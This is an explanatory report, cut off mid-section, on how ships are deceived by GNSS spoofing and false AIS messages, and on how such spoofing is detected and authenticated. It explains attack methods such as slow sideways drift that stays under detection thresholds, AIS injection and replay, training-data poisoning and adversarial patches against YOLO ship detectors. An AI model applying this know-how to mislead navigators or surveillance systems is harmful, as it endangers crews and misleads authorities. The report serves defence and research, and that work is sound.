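In GNSS spoofing, a ship's receiver computes a false position from counterfeit signals. The crew have not falsified anything and are the first to be deceived. The receiver passes the false position to the electronic chart, the system that keeps the ship on its track, and the AIS unit, which broadcasts it to nearby ships, shore stations and satellites. From there it reaches coast guards and tracking websites.

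In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys traced how false signals pass through the systems on a modern ship's bridge. They note that a backup receiver gives no protection, because it picks up the same counterfeit signals. Radar still measures the true distance and bearing of other ships. But if the radar display uses GNSS to hold the picture steady over the ground, the coastline appears to move, which an alert watchkeeper might notice.

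Crews do not always notice when their ship's displayed position is wrong. In 1995 an antenna cable came loose on the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* shortly after it left Bermuda. The GPS unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, and the crew trusted the display until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 kilometres off its track. Bridge systems now give a clearer warning when they lose the satellite signal. Spoofing may not trigger that warning, because the receiver still appears to have a good signal.

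In self-spoofing, the ship's receiver works and the crew know where they are, but the AIS unit sends out a false position. This deceives everyone outside the ship, including the coast guard, insurers and other vessels trying to avoid a collision. Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* describes a tanker that US forces seized off Venezuela. Before the seizure, its AIS placed it off Guyana while satellite images showed it near Venezuela.

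A more elaborate version appeared in the Black Sea in 2026. Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers sending false positions from identical devices, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026). Six of them reported two positions at once. One, the *Pirop*, appeared on 27 August both near the Bosporus and about 800 kilometres away.

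FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) explains that Turkey requires ships passing through the strait to transmit their position, so some tankers briefly sent their true position while still broadcasting a false one. The false coordinates helped expose these tankers because they never changed, whereas a ship's real coordinates shift slightly with waves and currents even at anchor. A more careful forger could avoid this mistake.

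Ships also falsify their identities. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes "handshakes", in which a tanker and a fishing vessel pass close to each other and swap AIS identities. If both then report their true positions, checking position alone will not reveal the swap.

Injection doesn't require a real ship. An attacker transmits false AIS messages by radio, and every receiver in range, including those on other ships' bridges, shows the invented ship. *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026) describes an attack near the Italian island of Elba in December 2019, when fictitious Dutch naval vessels filled the area and disrupted genuine transmissions. Researchers later simulated what one ship's bridge display would have shown, and the ship appeared to be on a collision course with more than a dozen fictitious vessels.

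False AIS messages can also enter tracking data over the internet. Tracking websites collect AIS reports from many shore receivers, and a false feed can add ships to the public map without any radio transmission. Ships and authorities in the area see nothing unusual on their own receivers. The false feed deceives people who use the website's data, who may include developers of surveillance software.

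Warships' positions are often faked. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) reported that the positions of over 100 warships, from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States, appeared to have been faked since August 2020, with signs of a common perpetrator. In June 2021, a false track showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa towards a Russian naval base in Crimea, while photographs showed both in port. Kessler and Zorri, in *AIS Spoofing*, suggest that the aim may have been to put pressure on NATO or to give a Russian audience "proof" of NATO aggression. Other faked signals look like pranks. Seatrade-Maritime's *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* lists ships with names such as *Jersey Devil 404*, but the publication could not establish who was behind them.

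Analysts often struggle to tell from the map which method produced a false track. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes ships that appeared to cross Antarctica and circle in the Utah desert, for which the possible causes included faulty transmitters, deliberate misuse and outside interference. The best clue is whether neighbouring ships are affected too, because counterfeit satellite signals usually reach more than one receiver. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) therefore keep only events in which several ships jump between similar places, but they warn that AIS data alone cannot establish the cause.

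### Why the signals allow it, and what can be checked

Civil GPS signals are unencrypted, follow a published format and carry largely predictable content. Most civil satellite-navigation signals also lack authentication, so a receiver has no built-in way to verify that a signal came from a satellite. Military GPS signals are unpredictable by design and much harder to counterfeit.

This does not protect a warship from impersonation on AIS, which is the same open system for everyone. Kessler and Zorri list three gaps besides the missing authentication: nothing shows whether someone has altered a message, the system accepts any latitude and longitude as correct, and messages carry no full timestamp to show when they were sent. The missing timestamp makes it possible to replay old messages as if they were current. In 2024 Kessler and Zorri showed a chart display of about a dozen vessels off Florida,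 two of which were replayed tracks from early 2021. Nothing on the display distinguished them from the real ones.

Much of what a receiver shows comes from two kinds of message. Position reports carry the rapidly changing data, and a separate message carries the ship's identity and voyage details. A shorter position report serves satellites. The main fields differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can check them:

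| AIS field | Where it comes from | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Radio identity number (MMSI) | Programmed into the unit | Licence records; the same number in use in two places |
| Position | GNSS receiver | Radar, camera or satellite image |
| Speed and course | Usually the GNSS receiver | Radar track |
| Heading and rate of turn | Compass and turn sensor | Camera; sharp satellite image for heading |
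| Status (under way, moored) | Crew | Radar track or repeated images |
| Name, call sign and IMO number | Programmed into the unit | Ship registers; name on the hull |
| Ship type and dimensions | Programmed into the unit | Ship registers; camera or satellite image |
| Draught | Crew | Photograph of how low the hull sits |
| Destination and arrival time | Crew | Port agents and schedules |

Comparing one AIS field with another is a much weaker test, because a forger can easily make the fields agree. For example, a forger can report a speed of 12 knots along with positions that advance at 12 knots.

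A ship's reported position and size are the easiest fields to verify, if a sensor is pointed at the right place. Identity is harder to verify because a radar image can show that a ship is a large tanker but not which one. The IMO number is meant to stay with a ship for life, but Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) found 46 numbers of scrapped tankers in active use, up from 19 a year earlier. A tanker using the number of a scrapped one of about the same size would pass a check of its dimensions.

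The first three digits of the radio identity number are a country code, but sources disagree about what it identifies. RNZ (2026), reporting on ten ships that falsely flew Tonga's flag, says the code identifies the flag, whereas Kessler and Zorri say it shows where the device is registered, which can be a different country. A mismatch between code and flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a ship, but probably not proof of fraud. Lloyd's List's *Shadow fleet tankers experiment with stateless identification numbers* reports that some tankers have altered their flag data to show no country at all.

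### Leading a yacht off course

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys showed how counterfeit GPS signals can affect a ship's course, using the 65-metre yacht *White Rose of Drachs* in the Mediterranean with the cooperation of its captain and crew. A device on board sent false signals to the yacht's antennas and received the real ones, so the researchers knew the yacht's true position throughout.

The crew followed a straight line on the chart and corrected the course whenever the displayed position strayed. Suppose the yacht is on the line but the display puts it 50 metres to the left. The captain steers right until the display shows the yacht back on the line, and the yacht is now 50 metres to the right of it. The researchers moved the yacht to one side by slowly shifting its displayed position to the other.

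They did this in three stages. They first made the false position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second until the yacht was 200 metres off its intended route. They then increased the drift to 2 metres per second until the yacht was about 700 metres off. Finally they stopped the drift, and the yacht sailed parallel to that route while the chart showed it on course.

A slow drift like this looks like an ocean current. Sailors can estimate a ship's position from its heading and its speed through the water, a method called dead reckoning. When the GNSS position differs from this estimate, they normally attribute the difference to current and wind, which they can't measure directly. A drift of 0.5 metres per second is about one knot, a plausible current. At the yacht's assumed speed of 15 knots, the crew can cancel the apparent drift with a course correction of less than four degrees, and after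 about seven minutes the yacht is 200 metres from where they think it is.

The researchers' detection method turns the sailor's comparison into a statistical test. At regular intervals, software predicts the position from heading, speed and its current estimate of the drift. It then subtracts the prediction from the GNSS position to get a difference ν, and computes

q = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

S describes how large the differences normally are in each direction, so q is the squared distance between prediction and measurement, counted in units of the expected error. An alarm sounds when q exceeds a threshold λ. The researchers set λ by the rate of false alarms that the crew will accept. With T as the time between tests and M as the average time between false alarms, the known distribution of q gives

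λ = 2 · ln(M/T)

With a test every 250 seconds and one false alarm a month, the alarm threshold λ is about 18.5. An alarm is then raised only when the distance between the GNSS position and the predicted position is at least about 4.3 times the expected error.

The time between tests has to be long enough for the false position to move detectably, but short enough that the ship is not in danger before the next test. For a corridor of 200 metres on either side of the line, the best interval was about 250 seconds. A false drift of 0.5 metres per second moves the position by 125 metres in that time. With the paper's settings for current and wind, this is only about three times the expected error of roughly 40 metres, and it usually raises no alarm. A drift of 2 metres per second moves the position by 500 metres, which is obvious.

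The experimental results were consistent with this. The researchers later ran the detector on the recorded data, using five different starting times for the tests. It missed the slow stage every time and caught the fast stage in four of the five cases before the yacht was 700 metres off course. In theory, the worst slow attack would take a ship out of a 200-metre corridor undetected about 90% of the time.

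The method works better when a ship has more room. With a limit of 3 kilometres and a test every 100 minutes, the worst-case figure falls to 67%, and with 7 kilometres it is close to zero. The method is therefore useful in the open ocean but weak in a harbour approach, where being a few hundred metres off course can put a ship on the rocks.

The test involved one yacht, with the device on board and the crew's consent, so it provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could do this from a distance. The yacht's speed log was also broken, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed, which adds an error that the detector could misclassify as current. But the main result, that the yacht left its route while its display showed it on course, doesn't depend on the detector.

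Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any method using only a ship's standard navigation instruments would catch a subtle attack in time. They thought comparing radar echoes with the charted coast would help considerably, but the two often align poorly even without an attack, and far from land there is no coast to compare. They recommended adding receivers that examine the satellite signal itself.

### What false reports do to AI

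The most direct effect is a phantom contact. A human watchkeeper who sees a ship on AIS but not on radar or through the window may decide to ignore it. A USV's software has to follow a rule, and both possible rules are risky. If it avoids every AIS contact, an attacker can steer the boat by inventing ships in its path, perhaps into shallow water. If it ignores contacts that appear only on AIS, it will also ignore real ships that its radar has missed. Large numbers of false messages can also overload equipment. Levy and colleagues cite a test in which a flood of such messages slowed, froze or crashed nearly 90% of the AIS setups.

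False AIS reports can also corrupt the data used to train a model. Labelling satellite images by hand is slow, so a developer may take the labels from AIS instead, marking a bright spot as a tanker if a tanker reported its position there. If a tanker and a fishing vessel have swapped AIS identities in a handshake, each ship's image gets the other's label. Checking each ship's length in the image against its label should catch many of these swaps, because few fishing vessels are as long as a tanker.

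A tanker using the stolen identity of a scrapped tanker is less obvious, and the effect on a model depends on the model's task. A model that only distinguishes ship types would be unaffected, because the label "tanker" is still correct. But a system that recognises individual tankers in satellite images, as the company TankerTrackers.com does, would learn the wrong name if it took its labels from AIS.

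Injected ships attach a ship label to empty water. A detector trained on enough of these labels would tend to give more false alarms. The labels also distort test results. If 3% of the ships in a test set exist only on AIS, a detector that finds every real ship will appear to miss 3% of the ships in the set, and a developer might lower the detection threshold unnecessarily.

Models of normal traffic are probably easier to corrupt, because they learn from the tracks themselves and may not use images. An anchored ship sends 480 reports a day, so ten ships that falsely report the same anchorage for a month add 144,000 positions. A model that learns from the density of reports would treat the area as a busy anchorage. If an undersea cable runs through it, a real ship loitering there would then look normal. Counting ships instead of reports reduces the effect, but an attacker can invent more ships.

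Developers can delete obviously false tracks, such as those that cross Antarctica, but plausible ones are much harder to find, and a replayed track contains the movements of a real ship. Kessler and Zorri warn that false tracks could poison models trained on AIS data, by accident or on purpose, and that forgers could use the same models to produce more convincing tracks. They present these as risks and give no example of such an attack.

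### A ship displaced by 20 kilometres

GNSS spoofing can also make a ship look dark even though its AIS is switched on. If counterfeit signals shift a cargo ship's GNSS position 20 kilometres to the north, its AIS unit broadcasts that false position, and no AIS report matches the ship's true location. An ordinary reception fault would not produce such a large error. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* puts the error from reflected satellite signals at a few metres and the displacement from spoofing at kilometres.

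When a radar satellite passes over, its image shows a bright spot at the ship's true position and open water at the reported one. The matching software searches for a ship near the AIS track's expected position at that moment. The bright spot is 20 kilometres away, so the probability that it belongs to this track is practically zero, and the software leaves both unmatched. The NavEYE formula for matching AIS reports to a ship's own radar would also reject the pair. Twenty kilometres north is about 0.18 degrees of latitude, which gives a D of 36, above the cut-off of 3.

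One ship whose crew faked nothing has now produced two anomalies. Its bright spot is listed as a dark vessel, and its AIS track appears to belong to a ship that isn't there. The empty water at the AIS position is strong evidence that no ship is there, because satellite software rarely misses a ship this large, but it would be weak evidence for a 12-metre boat.

The image doesn't show who is at fault, because a smuggler who falsified the ship's AIS position by 20 kilometres would produce the same image, as would a dark vessel and an unrelated phantom that happened to be 20 kilometres apart. If the bright spot is about 180 metres long and later images show it moving north at 12 knots, the spot and the track probably belong to the same ship. If other ships in the area also no longer match their AIS positions, counterfeit satellite signals are the likely cause. If only this ship is affected,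 self-spoofing becomes more likely, though a fault on board could still explain it.

Spoofing could badly mislead a patrol. Suppose a satellite image shows 100 ships, of which five carry no working AIS and another 30 have spoofed receivers. All 35 would be listed as dark vessels, including 30 ships whose crews weren't hiding, so a patrol that picked one at random would be wrong six times out of seven.

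The software may also match the cargo ship's track to the wrong ship. This can happen if a smuggler's ship of similar length, with its AIS off, happens to be close to the false position. The software then identifies the smuggler's ship as the cargo ship and drops it from the list of dark vessels, while the real cargo ship stays on the list.

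## How widespread is position spoofing, and can it be detected from ship tracks?

Position spoofing affects hundreds of ships at a time in several seas. It often leaves traces in AIS data because a deceived ship broadcasts its false position. Anna Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used this data for the first worldwide measurement of spoofing, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. They searched the tracks of over 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and found 31 areas where many ships reported wrong positions at the same time. They consider the evidence of spoofing strong in at least 22 of these areas. But their method relies on large, abrupt displacements, so it can miss an attacker who shifts a ship's reported position gradually.

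### Testing one ship at a time

The first stage looks for movements that no ship could make. The researchers ran each track through a Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating where a moving object is from a series of imprecise measurements. The filter predicts the next position by assuming that the ship keeps its speed and course:

prediction = last estimate + estimated velocity × elapsed time

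When the next AIS report arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1, and a larger K gives the reports more weight relative to the filter's own predictions. Constant speed is a reasonable assumption over a minute or two, because ships are heavy and change speed slowly. After a gap of more than seven minutes, the filter restarts.

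A report is anomalous if it fails any of three tests:

- It is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction.
- It implies a speed above 60 knots.
- It is on land, more than a kilometre from water.

These limits are generous. Reflected satellite signals cause errors of a few hundred metres at most, and fast patrol boats reach about 45 knots.

A container ship travelling at 15 knots should move about 460 metres in a minute. If its next report, one minute later, is 8 kilometres away, that position is at least 7.5 kilometres from the prediction and implies a speed of about 260 knots, so the report fails both the deviation test and the speed test.

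Now suppose an attacker shifts the ship's position sideways at half a knot, or about 15 metres a minute. The apparent speed hardly changes and each report lands within metres of the prediction, so the track passes every test. After an hour the ship is more than 900 metres from where its chart shows it, which could put it aground in a narrow channel. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the filter follows the false reports and predicts each new position from the last false one. It would still miss the attack after about five and a half hours, when the error reaches 5 kilometres.

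Single bad reports are common in AIS data, so the researchers also required anomalies to persist. An *episode* starts when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous, and ends after two hours without an anomaly. This rule probably misses some obvious spoofing too. If a ship jumps once and then follows a smooth false track at sea, the filter soon adjusts, and only the reports around the jump count as anomalous. The rule is better at catching ships whose positions keep jumping back and forth or appear on land. The researchers therefore also made a looser count of every ship with at least one anomalous report.

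### Comparing many ships

A faulty AIS unit can produce the same anomalies as a spoofer, but the fault affects only one ship. In the second stage, the researchers drew a line for each episode from the last normal report before it to the first normal report after it. Where lines from different ships cross, the anomalies may share a cause. The researchers then used a clustering program to look for places with at least five crossings within 50 kilometres.

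The 50-kilometre figure comes from the horizon, which limits the range of a transmitter on the ground much as it limits radar. Plausible antenna heights give ranges of 26 to 64 kilometres. A transmitter on an aircraft reaches further, and its interference could show up as several separate zones. One on a satellite reaches further still. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports that monitoring stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim helped trace powerful interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system.

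The researchers set aside ships whose anomalies no other ship shared, treating them as either faulty or self-spoofing. One was the *Hyperion*, a sanctioned tanker that reported positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normally. Between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels probably falsified their positions during the study, depending on the count used. A tanker that switches off AIS alarms its insurers and the ports it needs, so reporting a false position can be less conspicuous. People nearby can see the ship and aren't deceived, but regulators and analysts who rely on satellite data may be.

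### Where ships' positions went wrong

Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of the ships in the data. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. More than half of the affected ships had only one episode, and 8% had twenty or more.

The Black Sea was the worst area. Ships near Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk seemed to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days, and the track of the cruise ship *Astoria Grande* became almost unreadable. Off Israel and Gaza, ships appeared to jump to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the Gaza war. Air defences were probably trying to confuse drones and missiles. Crews will not believe a chart that shows their ship at an airport, but they have still lost satellite navigation.

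The strict count includes only ships that met the 70% rule. It differs from the looser count much more in some regions than in others:

| Region | Strict count | Looser count | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 | Corroborated |
| Israel and the Red Sea | 58 | 1,002 | Corroborated |
| Gulf of Mexico (peak) | 13 | 1,196 | Newly identified |
| Panama Canal (peak) | 9 | 559 | Newly identified |
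| Canary Islands (peak) | 7 | 403 | Newly identified |

In the Black Sea, the looser count is two and a half times the strict count, so the conclusion depends little on which rule is used. In the last three regions, the looser count is about 60 to 90 times the strict count, and the evidence under the strict rule comes from only a few ships.

The grades also call for some caution. The 22 zones consist of thirteen graded *corroborated*, because outside reports support them, and nine graded *newly identified*, because the pattern is distinctive but nobody had reported it. Another nine zones are only *suggestive*. The researchers graded most zones in regional groups, so the 22 include some weak ones. A zone in the Gulf of Thailand counts as corroborated because of spoofing documented in China, although Shanghai is almost 3,000 kilometres away. One off Norway counts as newly identified although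 its jumps formed no regular pattern and it was active for less than three days. A zone next to Kaliningrad was instead graded too low, as newly identified, although others had already reported spoofing there. The true number of spoofing zones is probably close to 22, but could be a few lower or higher.

### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea. According to Raymaker's account for Georgia Tech (2026), the crew had become disoriented after the ship's displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south and began moving in a new direction. The grounding caused millions of dollars in damage, and salvage took more than five weeks.

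The same false tracks had appeared in the data about four months earlier. On 21 January the position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan, as did the positions of at least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres at overlapping times. The false tracks from January and May had the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same equipment, or at least the same settings, was probably used both times.

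The researchers propose maps of spoofing risk modelled on weather charts, and such a warning might have helped the crew. But they found this match after the accident, when they knew where to look. A fair test would be to publish the warnings first and then count the groundings and near misses inside the marked areas.

The researchers also point to a zone they label Strait of Hormuz, which was active more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran. This zone is weaker evidence that spoofing can foreshadow conflict, because its location matches far less closely than that of the Red Sea zone. Its listed centre is near Abu Dhabi, over 250 kilometres from the strait, although the affected ships may have been elsewhere, since the centre is only the point where the jump lines cross.

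### Spoofing or bad data?

Nobody has a list of confirmed spoofing events to check these results against, so Raymaker and colleagues tested them indirectly. They ran the first stage on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, where it flagged 89 of about 90,600 ships. Hamburg had the highest rate, 0.8%, because several ships there used the same radio identity number. The control group is imperfect because it includes Hong Kong, and one of the corroborated zones is centred just west of the city. Even so, dense traffic alone doesn't produce many false alarms.

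They also varied the thresholds. All 31 zones reappeared with deviation limits from 2 to 10 kilometres. Requiring 90% of reports to be anomalous left only 17 zones. Apart from this and one other extreme setting, the zones that disappeared had 12 ships or fewer. Finally, a typical zone contained ships from 30 flag states, and so many unrelated owners are unlikely to have faked their positions in the same way at the same time.

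The researchers call their result a lower bound because their thresholds only remove activity. That holds only if the zones they found are real. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper raised the concern that, without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how many detections are false or how many events the method misses.

On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump at the same time along north–south and east–west lines, some over thousands of kilometres. The researchers suspect spoofing, perhaps a US military test. But AIS sends latitude and longitude as separate numbers, and an error in just one of them moves a ship's reported position along such a line. Winkel and colleagues, who built the detection tool SeaSpoofFinder, therefore discard all jumps of this shape. The Canary Islands zone, across the Atlantic, also peaked that day, which one local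 transmitter can't explain. However, public US data from coastal receivers show the same jumps, so if the cause was a fault, it did not arise inside the commercial data feed. The event is probably best treated as unexplained.

SeaSpoofFinder uses a stricter test, which requires at least two ships within about 10 kilometres of each other to jump to reported positions within about 10 metres of each other. The test rests on the assumption that receivers locked onto the same false signal compute nearly the same position. From December 2025 to February 2026 it found such jumps near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and Novorossiysk, and in Haifa's harbour, where ships' reported positions again jumped to Queen Alia airport. It also found them in Moscow for two days in December, probably on river boats. Two teams using different data, a year apart, found ships displaced to the same Jordanian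 airport and into circles in the same part of the Black Sea, which is the best evidence that the main zones are real.

The strict rule still fails around Amsterdam. Many ships there pass both of the tool's stages in a pattern that seems to repeat every day, and some appear briefly in Africa. Winkel and colleagues attribute part of this to "back-to-port" jumps, in which a ship at sea suddenly reappears in the port it left. When several ships from the same port do this, it looks just like spoofing. One of Raymaker's newly identified zones also calls for caution, because its centre on the Dutch–German coast is less than 200 kilometres from Amsterdam.

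### Removing data faults first

Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, analysed about 966 million messages from 37,460 ships in Korean waters in November and December 2024. Before looking for interference, they removed two kinds of fault. In the first, two ships use the same identity number, so software that joins their reports into one track shows a single ship jumping between two places. In the second, the network resends a message late with a new timestamp.

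About a third of the ships had at least one late message. In one documented case, a ship was moving at 7.1 metres per second when the network repeated its position 57 seconds late. If the ship's last genuine report had arrived five seconds before the repeat, the ship would appear to have jumped back about 370 metres, at over 140 knots. It would fail a 60-knot speed test even though its GPS and AIS were both working. A shore station that forwards messages late could cause the same error for every ship in its range, so comparing ships might not expose the false alarm.

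The team then applied a motion test much like Raymaker's, with a limit of 30 metres per second (58 knots) and a filter that also allows for steady turns. About a million reports failed, 86% of them from 76 ships with persistent faults. The team grouped the failures by place and time and kept only groups involving several ships, which left 424 reports in 48 events consistent with spoofing. Without these steps, nearly all of a monitoring system's alerts would come from broken equipment.

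Park and colleagues also looked for jamming, which the other two methods can't detect because a jammed ship often stops reporting its position. They flagged any gap between a ship's reports that was longer than a minute and at least three times its usual interval. Since 65% of ships had at least one such gap, the evidence again has to come from several ships at once. On 26 December, five ships within 10 kilometres of one another southwest of Jeju Island stopped reporting together for 16 minutes, while 356 others within about 150 kilometres kept reporting. In all, the team found 98 such events.

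The jamming example is more convincing than the spoofing one. In the spoofing example, the reported positions of two of three neighbouring ships repeatedly jumped by about 200 metres, which is within the range of error that Raymaker and colleagues attribute to reflected signals. South Korea's military did announce GPS jamming in the Yellow Sea that November, which shows that real interference occurred, but the announcements lack the times and places needed to confirm any single event.

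### Interference in 2026

The war with Iran turned the Gulf into one of the most disturbed areas for satellite navigation. Interference reports peaked in March, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that relays warnings to merchant ships. By early August reports were below that peak, and the office was more concerned about missiles and drones. On 24 September the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) described interference in the Gulf as recurring, and on 12 November it said that interference had increased there and persisted in the Strait of Hormuz.

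The number of affected ships is much less certain. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) puts it at up to 1,000 a day near the strait. If that is right, most of them must be at anchor or sailing elsewhere in the region, because only about 138 ships a day passed through the strait even before the war, and US-assisted traffic averaged 34 a day in November. ESA cites a worldwide count by the monitoring company GPSPATRON of more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. That would put the first quarter at about 1,250, fewer than the 2,663 ships with episodes in Raymaker's ten weeks or so of data. The two counts evidently measure different things, so neither is a good check on the other.

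War also removes the data that track-based detection needs. JMIC warns that Iranian forces put particular pressure on ships with AIS switched on, which gives crews a reason to switch it off. A zone could then look calmer in the data because fewer ships are reporting.

GPS interference can occur in peacetime and without an adversary. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, radioed the port's traffic service to say that they had lost GPS. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) found position jumps in the AIS reports of at least seven vessels, and one ship's AIS went silent for nearly an hour. The reported speed of a container ship briefly exceeded 100 knots. Aircraft and fixed reference stations also recorded the disturbance, making this one of the few events with evidence beyond AIS. The Coast Guard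 named a GPS test as the likely cause, and all the ships reached port safely.

Raymaker's strict rule would probably have missed this event. The largest jumps lasted only a few minutes, and the rule needs anomalies in 70% of a half-hour window, which is 21 minutes if reports arrive at a steady rate. A tanker in the same event seemed to reach just over 30 knots, too slow to fail the speed test. Shortening the window would catch more events like this one, but it would also flag more data faults.

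### Could a trained model do better?

All three methods use fixed physical rules, whereas a *learned anomaly detector* is trained on past traffic to recognise normal behaviour. Typically, a neural network learns to predict a ship's next position from its recent track, and software raises an alarm when the reported position is too far from the prediction. The network can learn that tankers in one strait keep to a certain lane or slow down at a certain buoy. The detector could then flag a ship that moves at a plausible speed but in an unusual place, which a 60-knot limit cannot do.

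There is little evidence that this works for spoofing. Park and colleagues note that learned detectors do worse on rare or unfamiliar patterns, and spoofing is both in most waters. They add that most studies look at one ship at a time, so they can't use the strongest sign of spoofing, and that an operator can seldom tell from a detector's alarm whether the fault lies with GPS, the AIS network or the ship. A 2022 survey by Wolsing and colleagues covered 44 papers on detecting unusual AIS tracks, and according to Park's team, none had tested its method on confirmed interference. Some researchers instead insert artificial spoofing into real tracks, which lets them measure error rates cleanly, but only for the kinds of spoofing they thought to simulate.

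Spoofing that goes on for months also contaminates training data. A model trained on last year's traffic off Novorossiysk may learn that circular tracks are normal there. Developers can remove spoofed tracks before training, but they still need a rule-based detector to find them.

A trained model is unlikely to detect slow drift either. In the yacht experiment, the displayed positions stayed close to the planned line while the yacht left its route, and a model can't learn to find an error that leaves no trace in the positions. The compass heading still gives a faint clue, because a crew correcting for a false drift steers slightly off the displayed course. For one ship this looks like the effect of an ordinary current, but software might notice if every ship in an area seemed to meet a current that ocean forecasts didn't predict. None of the three methods includes this check.

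Detectors that examine the radio signal have more information than those that use only positions. ESA is supporting several projects of this kind. One uses satellite-navigation receivers on mobile-phone towers, and in another the Swiss company onocoy is training AI to separate real signals from spoofed ones. Onocoy's work is early and relies partly on simulated spoofing. Networks on land can't cover the open ocean, so ship tracks will probably remain the main source of evidence there.

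### Authenticating the signals

Rejecting false signals at the receiver would be better than detecting them later from ship tracks. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service for this since July 2025, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Each satellite adds to its navigation message a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and releases the key some seconds later. The receiver uses the key to recompute the code and checks that the two codes match. A forger can't produce the right code until the key is public, and by then receivers no longer accept codes made with that key. To confirm that a key is genuine, the receiver repeatedly applies a one-way function, which turns each key into the one released before it, until it reaches a first key that carries a digital signature.

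This authentication stops an attacker from inventing a navigation message, but not from recording genuine signals and resending them with a delay. The recorded codes are still correct, but a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, which the delay makes wrong. A receiver can limit the attack by checking the time against its own clock, though small delays may still go undetected. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming, and it helps only ships whose receivers support it. The United States has designed a counterpart for civil GPS, called Chimera, that would protect the timing as well, and launched an experimental satellite in August 2025 to test it. The ordinary civil GPS signal, which most ships rely on, has no such protection.

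AIS has a different problem, which is limited capacity. A position report holds 168 bits and a common type of digital signature takes 512, so signing every report would fill the radio channels in busy waters. The planned successor, the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), keeps AIS and adds faster channels that could carry signatures. Somebody would also have to issue keys to ships of every flag and revoke any that are stolen. Ordinary AIS will stay in use for years in any case, and attackers can send unsigned reports as long as receivers accept them.

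Digitally signing every AIS report would solve only part of the problem. It would make it very hard to inject a phantom warship from shore, and signed times would expose replayed tracks. But a signature proves only which unit sent a report, not that the position is true. A crew whose receiver had accepted counterfeit satellite signals would unknowingly send a false position with a valid signature. A tanker crew that falsified its own position would also produce valid signatures, unless the AIS unit contained a tamper-proof receiver, and two crews could still swap identities by swapping units.

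## How are camera-based ship detectors fooled?

A camera can show whether a ship is where its AIS report places it, without relying on a message that an attacker could forge. To fool a camera-based detector, an attacker has to change either the image file or the scene in front of the lens. Changing the file works well in experiments but requires access to the computer that handles the images. Putting a pattern on a hull doesn't require that access, but it is less reliable and researchers have tested it far less. Digitally added patches have hidden about half of the ships in overhead images. In the most dramatic result at sea, an uncrewed boat ran into another vessel, but researchers had tampered with its detector's training data beforehand.

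### Hiding, relabelling and inventing ships

A detector is harder to fool than a classifier because it scores many overlapping candidate boxes instead of giving the whole image one label. Most experiments on ships use YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors that anyone can download. One version, YOLOv8, scores 8,400 boxes in a 640-by-640-pixel image.

A detector usually produces several high-scoring boxes for the same ship, and the software reduces them to one. It first discards every box below the detection threshold. Then it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats these two steps with the remaining boxes. Suppose a trawler has five heavily overlapping boxes with scores of 0.82, 0.78, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.34, and the threshold is 0.3. The operator sees only the 0.82 box. If an attack lowers its score to 0.1, the 0.78 box replaces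 it and the trawler stays on the screen. To hide the trawler, the attacker has to push all five scores below 0.3.

An attacker who wants a detector to mislabel a ship can leave the bounding boxes unchanged, but has to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the right one. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans* describes how researchers manipulated a model that had been trained to recognise a submarine, so that it identified the submarine as something completely unrelated. Getting a warship labelled as a fishing boat is harder, because the attacker needs one particular wrong class rather than any wrong class.

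Making the detector report a ship that isn't there is, in theory, the easiest of the three attacks, because only one box over empty water has to score above the confidence threshold. The effect on a USV is much like that of a phantom AIS contact.

### How well attacks transfer between detectors

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, measured how well attacks built on a substitute detector work against other detectors on ship images. Their attack repeats the one-step recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues ten times:

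xₜ₊₁ = clip[xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL*)]

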